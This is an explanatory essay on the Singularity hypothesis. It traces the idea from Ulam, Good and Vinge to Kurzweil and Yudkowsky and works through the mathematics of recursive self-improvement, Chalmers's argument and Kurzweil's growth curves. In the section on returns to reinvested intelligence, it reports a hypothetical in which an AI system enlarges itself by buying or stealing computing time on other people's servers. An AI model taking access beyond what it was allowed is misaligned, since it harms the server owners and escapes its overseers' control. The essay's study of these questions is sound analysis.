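# The Singularity hypothesis: the case for runaway machine intelligence, and what its acceptance by scientists, companies and public bodies shows

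## What the Singularity hypothesis says and where it came from

The Singularity hypothesis holds that technological growth, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, will become so fast that human affairs as people know them cannot continue. Most proponents expect the growth to come from a loop. In this loop, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one sooner than the engineers could have, and the next arrives sooner still. Writers on the subject call the loop recursive self-improvement when an AI system does the improving, and call the runaway progress they expect from it an intelligence explosion. The result would be superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

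The Singularity hypothesis goes much further than the claim that machines will one day match people. An economist could expect AI systems to do every office job within ten years and still reject the Singularity, because they think each further improvement will take more effort than the last. The hypothesis also leaves open whether the result would be good. Its supporters have included people who look forward to living forever and people who think human extinction is a serious possibility.

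### How the word travelled

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its size grows without bound as x approaches zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician, his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" only for an extreme case, in which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value but settles on none. Ulam did not say whether either man meant the phrase so strictly.

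Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase is weak evidence that von Neumann predicted the singularity, though people often cite it as his prediction. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, put none of it in quotation marks and did not say which of them brought up the singularity. They were talking about technology in general, not machine intelligence. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already in the draft Ulam sent to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, at the end of December 1957, and that Oppenheimer "would not change a word", so it was not an accident of editing. Ulam thought von Neumann's record as a forecaster was mixed. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but the new calamity he considered extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

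The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the hypothesis. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, and coined "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once such a machine began designing machines. He opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought someone would more likely than not do so before the end of the twentieth century.

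Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his recollection that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He wrote about the idea in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and he lists that piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

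In *Omni* Vinge compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which altered the meaning of "singularity". An essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explains that no light escapes from inside a black hole's boundary, called the event horizon, and that the known laws of science stop yielding predictions at the singularity in the middle. The conversation in Ulam's memoir had been about the speed of change, but Vinge was concerned that nobody could see beyond the change. He faced this difficulty as a novelist, and wrote that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. In the stories he later collected as *Across Realtime* (1991), a few people return from a kind of suspension outside time to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared.

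Ten years after the *Omni* article, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He differed from von Neumann in treating superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity, and he thought that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

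Later writers did not keep to that meaning. In a 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the Singularity is the time when the effort to keep up with technology overwhelms people, and it involves no superior mind. In 2011, a *New Yorker* writer required only artificial intelligence "as strong as, if not stronger than" humankind, whereas Vinge had required a mind plainly beyond it. A claim that the Singularity is near, or has begun, is therefore unclear unless we know which of these events the speaker means.

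The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularise the word. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he described a period, rather than a moment, in which rapid technological change transforms human life irreversibly, and he used long historical trends to date it to about 2045. From 2006 to 2012 believers and critics could meet at an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence organised it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000, and it is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

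### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) was frustrated that people conflated different theories under the word "Singularity". He sorted the theories into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, argues that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. People who expect as much change in the rest of their lives as in their past will therefore underestimate how much will change. In its strong form, the school holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

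Vinge represents the event-horizon school, which holds that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. Proponents of the strong version say nobody can know anything about that future. They argue that a person could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, only by playing chess at its level, and that the same limit applies to predicting any mind smarter than one's own.

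Good and Yudkowsky himself stand for the intelligence explosion. If intelligence is the source of technology, then technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. Yudkowsky's strong version borrows from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction runs away once each fission sets off more than one other on average. If each improvement in intelligence likewise triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, progress will move at the pace of transistors instead of neurons and will reach superintelligence before it meets a physical limit. (Researchers have since divided this school again. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone can drive from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well.)

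Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. She would be assuming that she can foresee what minds smarter than hers will do, which the event-horizon school denies. She would also be assuming that those minds will keep to the pace set by human engineers, although progress in an intelligence explosion would be faster.

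He did not spell out the clash between the event-horizon and explosion schools, which looks milder. To say that the ascent will run quickly to superintelligence is already to predict something past the horizon, so what lies there cannot be "absolutely unpredictable" if the explosion school is right. But the chess example suggests a compromise. A weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. If only the moves are unpredictable, the two schools are compatible, though the event-horizon school then gives up much of its strong claim.

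Vinge's own paper fits the scheme badly, because he took his dates largely from the steady curve of improvement in computer hardware and his mechanism from Good. Only the idea that the future becomes unpredictable was distinctively his. Yudkowsky's view allows this combination, since he considers the core claims compatible. A writer goes wrong by using the curve to date the arrival of superhuman AI and then using the same curve to predict events in the decades afterwards.

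Yudkowsky's list also had a mock entry, "apocalyptism", by which he meant the impression, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some nerds expect something huge but unspecified. He required a thesis to have premises and a conclusion, and excluded apocalyptism because it had neither.

### Three shapes of growth

The schools disagree partly about the shape of the growth curve, and in everyday speech people confuse exponential with hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Its curve can look vertical if the graph's vertical axis is short enough, but it never is. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth speeds up at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling. In the table, each quantity starts at 100 and reaches 120 after one period.

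| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (20% per period) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | 299 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 | no finite value |
| S-shaped (ceiling at 300) | 100 | 120 | 141 | 163 | 184 | 203 | 221 |

The exponential quantity doubles every 3.8 periods. The hyperbolic quantity takes three periods to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into six periods, so the last cell of the row has no figure.

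After two periods the three quantities stand at 144, 150 and 141. If the measurements were off by a few per cent, nobody could tell the curves apart. Three periods later the hyperbolic quantity is more than twice the exponential one and almost three times the S-shaped one. A few early data points are therefore weak evidence for any of the three curves, and this problem affects nearly every attempt to test the hypothesis.

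Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. A formula that gives infinity for a certain date must stop being accurate before then, so nobody has to believe that a real quantity will become infinite. The hypothesis requires growth to follow such a curve only long enough to outpace human institutions. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he described ever more intelligent entities arriving at ever shorter intervals, which, strictly speaking, is not exponential. The Extropians, a circle of technological optimists active in the 1990s, made a larger error. Yudkowsky reports that their list of frequently asked questions once defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. That is the middle of an S-curve, so a critic who expects progress to level off could accept the definition without conceding anything.

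### From believers to activists

"Singularitarian" now usually means someone who expects the Singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about safely. Originally, a Singularitarian only had to believe in the idea or spread it. Mark Plus, an Extropian writer, coined the word in 1991 for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) words the older definition differently, as someone who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a Singularity.

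According to the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian" when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed. From then on a Singularitarian was "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky graded this commitment at 25% for helping when a chance came up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, from the same year, he said he intended to spend his life bringing about the future it described.

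The *Principles* also set limits on who could use the name. The Singularity had to be a natural event that people cause with technology. Anyone who believed it was the Armageddon of some religion was welcome to help, but should keep that belief out of the engineering. The Singularity also had to happen to everybody, so a person who hoped to upload her own mind first and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. Yudkowsky plainly expected critics to call these ideas religious. He also made that charge easier to make, because under the heading "Apotheosis" the same document holds out the prospect of endless growth for every human being.

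Within about eight months of co-founding the institute, Yudkowsky began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from hastening superintelligence to the problem of making it friendly. He later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so the *Principles* are good evidence of the movement's early beliefs but not of his later views. Other people used the name "Singularitarian" more loosely. LessWrong points to a chapter of Kurzweil's book titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Kurzweil extended the term to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which is close to the 1991 sense of a believer in the Singularity.

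How much a person's agreement with the hypothesis counts as evidence depends partly on whether she merely expects the Singularity or works for it. A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense is trying to make the prediction come true and needs recruits, unlike an astronomer, who cannot bring about the eclipse she predicts. Vinge expected the idea to win acceptance in any case. He wrote in 1993 that as the event came closer it would loom over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace", so on his account wide acceptance would be a sign that the Singularity was approaching. But ideas also become commonplace because people sell them or find comfort in them. Whether the hypothesis is right and what its acceptance by scientists, companies and public bodies shows are therefore two questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

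## The argument from machines that design machines

The best-known argument for the Singularity hypothesis takes up a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. His ultraintelligent machine, which beats people at every such activity, would therefore beat them at design too, and "could design even better machines". He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Step by step, the argument is:

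1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than any human can. Since humans designed it, it can design a better machine than itself.
4. Each better machine is good enough at design to make the next step no harder than the last.
5. The machines do what they are able to do.
6. So a run of ever better machines follows, without slowing down, and leaves human intelligence far behind.

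Good did not state the fourth step in this passage, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because even if a machine is better than its designer, its own successor may be harder to design.

Step 3 also has a smaller gap. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of people contribute to the design of a computer. A machine that outdoes each of them individually might still do less than all of them together. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff supplied a reply in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, he argued, but its owners could transfer its memory to the next one at little cost. They could then run as many artificial designers as they could afford hardware for.

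### Vinge's version

In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his symposium paper, Vinge (1993) kept Good's loop and added a reason to expect it to be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which must test every change on living creatures. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such tests much faster still to open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

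Any source of better designers would start the loop, so Vinge considered four routes rather than AI alone. He thought the routes that amplify human intelligence, through networks and closer links between people and computers, were very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. Someone with a doctorate and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Every route except the biological one needs better hardware, so he based his dates on the hardware trend. He named definite years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline in a "within thirty years" prediction moves each time someone repeats it.

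Vinge also wrote that, if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result was mixed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that the regular doubling of serial processor speed broke down in 2004, but the number of transistors per square centimetre stayed on its old curve.

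Vinge based his claim that prediction would fail after the Singularity on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind running faster, and he thought many speculations about superintelligence were only about such minds. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog's life. If not, people are to strongly superhuman minds as dogs are to people, and the models of the world that people built by watching one another no longer apply. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to". The dog analogy gives a reason to think that a world with superintelligence would be hard to foresee, but not that superintelligence will arrive quickly.

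### A series that adds up to four years

The near-vertical curve comes from an argument about speed, which Yudkowsky gave in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In the passage that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes from it, computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work. Suppose the engineers are AI systems that think at human speed. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and because they run on computers, they now think twice as fast. They get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

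2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

The growth is therefore hyperbolic, with infinitely many doublings inside four years. The tenth takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes.

Yudkowsky also made the argument on the Extropians' mailing list, where he claimed that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". The economist Robin Hanson (1996) raised two objections in his reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*.

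His first was that computing power is not the same as intelligence. The engineers in Yudkowsky's series get faster but no cleverer, so they are only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense. Chalmers likewise separates a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and says either could happen without the other.

Hanson also wanted an argument for the claim that computer power doubles with every two years of the engineers' thinking, when history shows only that it doubles every two years on the calendar. Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, or receiving sealed machines from 2018. Yudkowsky thought it badly wrong to expect chip progress to fall back to its 1998 rate in the first case or speed up tenfold in the second. Better computers do not help engineers much if the slow part of the work is their own thinking.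 The series therefore begins only when the engineers themselves run on the chips.

Yudkowsky imagined minds that ran a million times as fast as ours, which would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He asked whether they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. Anyone who answers no has accepted that the pace of chip design depends on how fast the engineers think, rather than on a fixed period of time. But the example speeds up only thinking, and faster designers would not make a factory run a million times faster.

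Solomonoff had already reached a finite date in 1985 by a different route. Chalmers credits him with the speed argument, but the quantity that grows in his equations is the number of researchers. Let N be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. R is the amount spent each year on artificial researchers. In this notation his equations are

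dN/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·N

By the first equation, the community grows in proportion to the money spent and to what the money buys. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of the original size halves the cost of computing every four years. Cheaper computing buys more researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper. Combining the equations gives

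dN/dt = A(N² − 1)/2 + R

Because the community's size appears squared, it becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. If the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, this takes about 11 years. Cutting that budget to a tenth lengthens the wait to about 21 years. The second equation contains the hidden fourth step of Good's argument, that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of improvement, however many of the easy improvements they have already made.

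Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He doubted his equations' assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling, which until then had depended on a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. No one yet had a machine that was useful at improving itself, either. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, did well in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for its own operation.

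### The generation ratio

Whether a series like Yudkowsky's has a finite total depends on the generation ratio, q, which is the time one doubling takes divided by the time the doubling before it took. If the first doubling takes T years and q stays constant, the second takes qT, the third q²T, and n doublings take

T(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) years

When q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time never exceeds T/(1 − q). With T = 2 and q = 0.5, this limit is Yudkowsky's four years. When q is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth slows but never stops. In the table, the first doubling always takes two years.

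| q | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take | Time limit for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 hours | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 13.0 years | 17.6 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | none |
| 1.1 | 4.7 years | 31.9 years | 114.5 years | none |

Exponential growth would produce five doublings in the first ten years. If q is 0.9, there are between six and seven doublings in that time and infinitely many in the next ten years.

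Suppose each doubling needs d times as much design work as the last and makes the designers g times as productive. Then q = d/g, and the fourth step of Good's argument is the claim that d is never larger than g. In Yudkowsky's series, the work stays the same (d = 1) and the designers double in speed (g = 2), so q is 0.5. If the work also doubles each time, q is 1 and the result is ordinary exponential growth instead of an explosion. If the work triples, q is 1.5 and progress slows down, even though every machine is a better designer than its predecessor.

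Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why he expected Moore's law to keep its usual pace after superintelligent machines took over the engineering. Kurzweil answered on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them, which means that d equals g. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. He added that if chips became harder to improve quickly enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made much slower progress than they did.

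Human effort did not stay constant, which weakens that reply. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially growing amounts of money and researchers' time into successive generations of chips, and that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. On those facts, d was between 1 and 2 for chips, so engineers who became twice as productive with each doubling would have a generation ratio below 1. They might not become twice as productive, and the result could differ for AI software, where researchers have tried to measure the returns.

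Mathematicians can treat the growth as continuous instead of dividing it into generations. The usual form is

dI/dt = cI^k

where I is capability, c is a positive constant and k sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The time needed to climb from I to 2I is proportional to I^(1−k). Doubling I multiplies that time by 2^(1−k), so the generation ratio is q = 2^(1−k). If k is 1, q is 1 and growth is exponential. If k is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. If k is above 1, they get shorter, and the solution is

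I(t) = I₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(k−1)), with t* = 1/((k − 1)·c·I₀^(k−1))

Here I₀ is the starting capability, and t* is the finite date at which the denominator reaches zero. Yudkowsky's series corresponds to k = 2. If the engineers benefit from every small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling, t* is 2.9 years rather than four.

Ever shorter doublings do not guarantee a finite date, because q can approach 1. Suppose the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so that the first four take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. The total time then grows without limit. But the first thousand doublings would still take only about 15 years, and the Singularity hypothesis needs far fewer than that.

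### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, wanted a version of the argument in which an opponent would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are:

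1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

David Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. In his argument, "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, so he was far more cautious than Good or Vinge. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

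He offered two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Programs and learning algorithms are extendible, since programmers nearly always find ways to improve them. Biological reproduction is not extendible. Brain emulation is not extendible on its own either, because a more accurate copy of a human brain is no more intelligent than the brain.

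The third premise is Good's inference. It rests on an assumption that Chalmers identified and called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, the 49th generation would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer.

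Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A gain of 10% might allow the next generation a gain of only 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but the gains compound to only about 21%, and no later machine gets beyond that level. Good's argument fails if returns diminish this quickly, because each machine can design a better one and still make little progress overall.

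Chalmers thought such diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this type. He answered that small differences in ability often make a large difference to what people design, and contrasted Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. This single comparison is weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because it suggests that ability matters a great deal at a given moment, while the thesis requires that designers can still make the next improvement after they have made the earlier ones. When Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the growth assumptions as scientifically implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022).

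Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't specify how long the process will take. Forty-nine generations could take a year or a millennium. Chalmers saw this and justified "soon after" with another premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

The thesis also requires a scale on which intelligence can rise "proportionately". If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each is twice as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their relative gains shrink. Chalmers therefore allowed only scales that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of intelligence. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he restated the argument using any capacity, such as programming, in which a gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have it. Other abilities would then explode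 only if they rose along with that capacity, which he found more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

Each of Chalmers's claims holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this clause covers anything that might get in the way. He also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++.

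The published paper gives the definitions and limits what counts as a defeater. A defeater can only stop machines from using an ability they have. If they lack the ability to design better successors, a premise is false. But Chalmers conceded in a footnote that the distinction is unclear for shortages of resources. For example, AI systems might have good ideas for better AI systems but too few chips to test them. If that shortage counts as a defeater, his conclusion can be true even if no explosion ever happens.

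Chalmers considered a lack of will or deliberate prevention the most likely reasons runaway machine intelligence might not happen. He had discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, and they agreed that the government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. Vinge had argued in 1993 that automation offered such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

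### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Three years after Chalmers's paper, Yudkowsky restated the problem as one about investment. An AI system could use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which would let it think more. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked how large they are.

He illustrated the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new neutrons, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down. It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

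Yudkowsky meant the pile as an illustration, not as evidence, but it shows that growth can be dangerous even if the doubling time never shrinks, which the finite-time formulas obscure. A chain reaction with a constant multiplication factor and a constant delay grows exponentially, so its generation ratio is 1. If it doubles every tenth of a second, it is dangerous because the doubling time is so short. An AI system whose abilities doubled every week would likewise outpace any government, even if its growth stayed exponential.

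He then sketched three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If 1,000 units of thinking produce a gain of 6.908 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding that gain to the 1,000 units raises the result only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, returns stay slightly above the break-even point, as they have in the world economy for decades. No single AI system matters much compared with billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Growth that fast would still be an upheaval, but Yudkowsky thought it would leave people some chance to react.

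He argued that the outcome would be an "intelligence explosion". His main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. People have also never been able to use the profits of farming, science or computing to make their brains larger or faster. An AI system could make equivalent improvements to itself promptly, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

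The evolutionary evidence is indirect, since the improvements that are hard to make by natural selection may differ from those that are hard to make by engineering. Yudkowsky called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". He also listed facts that seem to favour the fizzle. For example, giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. But better algorithms can raise ratings without more computing power. Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue used to reach about 2,700.

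Yudkowsky concluded from this mixture that there is no general law of returns to intelligence. He proposed that each side write down its assumptions about what produces growth, so that others could check them against history. Good had thought the explosion unquestionable, but nearly fifty years later Yudkowsky, its leading advocate, presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Waiting for factories, and the limits of physics

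The simplest objection to the link between better machines and faster progress is that design is only part of the work. In the series that starts with a two-year doubling, if nine tenths of the two years is thinking, which speeds up with the computers, and one tenth is factory work and physical testing, which does not, the doublings take 24, 13, 8 and 5 months, and never less than 2.4 months. The generation ratio begins at 0.55 and climbs towards 1, so growth settles into an exponential curve instead of becoming infinite at a finite date.

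This point rules out the infinity, but it may not rule out the Singularity. At one doubling every 2.4 months, computing power grows 32-fold each year, compared with about 1.4-fold when people did the engineering. If factory work and testing took up half of the original two years instead, each doubling would take at least a year, and computing power would at most double each year. So how much of the process cannot speed up matters more than the shape of the formula.

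Chalmers likewise expected the laws of physics to stop the series before infinity, and claimed only that speed and intelligence might rise to somewhere near the physical limits. His own example shows that large gains in intelligence do not require infinite speed. Each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Without limits, speed and intelligence both become infinite within four years. If speed instead stops rising at about a thousand times the human level, the machines reach that limit after ten generations, just before the four years are up, when they are only 2.6 times as intelligent as the first designers. Each generation then takes 17 hours, so the machines become a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers in another four weeks.

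The result depends on how far above the human brain the limits lie. There seems to be a great deal of room for more speed. Yudkowsky points out that neurons fire about 200 times a second at most, that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that the brain gives off roughly a million times more heat per operation than physics requires. He infers that thinking could run at least a million times faster. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much better a mind could think at a given speed. Chalmers's best reason for expecting room there too is that evolution produced humans only recently, and it would be surprising if it had already come close to the upper limit.

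## The argument from the historical curve

Kurzweil argues that technology has been speeding up for as long as it has existed, and that the Singularity will arrive if this trend continues for a few more decades. His argument does not need Good's premise that a machine will outdo its designers at design, so a person can accept either argument and doubt the other. Good's argument depends on how hard the next improvement will be, while Kurzweil's depends on whether the historical record is sound and whether the future will resemble it.

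### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each advance helps produce the next, in biological evolution as well as in technology. Any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually flattens. Engineers then switch to another method, which begins its own steep climb. Overall progress can therefore stay exponential even though no single technology grows that way indefinitely. This is his answer to the objection that exponential growth always runs out of room, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat.

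His best evidence is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy. They belong to five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted this curve:

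C(t) = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year t. The doubling time on this curve is 4.1 years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. Kurzweil calls such growth "double exponential", because the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially. C never becomes infinite, because the doubling times shorten only about as quickly as in the earlier 2/n series. Kurzweil accepts this, and expects only that technology will change too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

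He also offered a simple model of the cause. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the money spent on computing each year, with a and b constant:

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

Growth is exponential with a fixed doubling time if N is constant, but the doubling time shrinks if N grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip, but the equations give double exponential growth.) The acceleration in this model therefore comes from rising budgets, not from the feedback between computers and knowledge. Budgets cannot outgrow the world economy for ever, and once they level off, the doubling time stops shrinking. Like Solomonoff's equations, the model does not account for the possibility that improvements get harder to find.

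Kurzweil estimated that a human brain can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing capacity around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing with them could not tell them from people. A critical essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and his forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

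### Milestones counted back from the present

Kurzweil extends the law beyond computing, claiming that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He gets that figure by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 15,000 years. The larger problem is that there is no unit for measuring a year of progress.

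Kurzweil's substitute is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots great events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil expected critics to say he had picked events to fit the line, so he also plotted fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These lists showed the same acceleration.

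Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had collected those lists, thought them too weak for the purpose. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that he received one list without dates and filled them in himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. One came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online, and the fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others.

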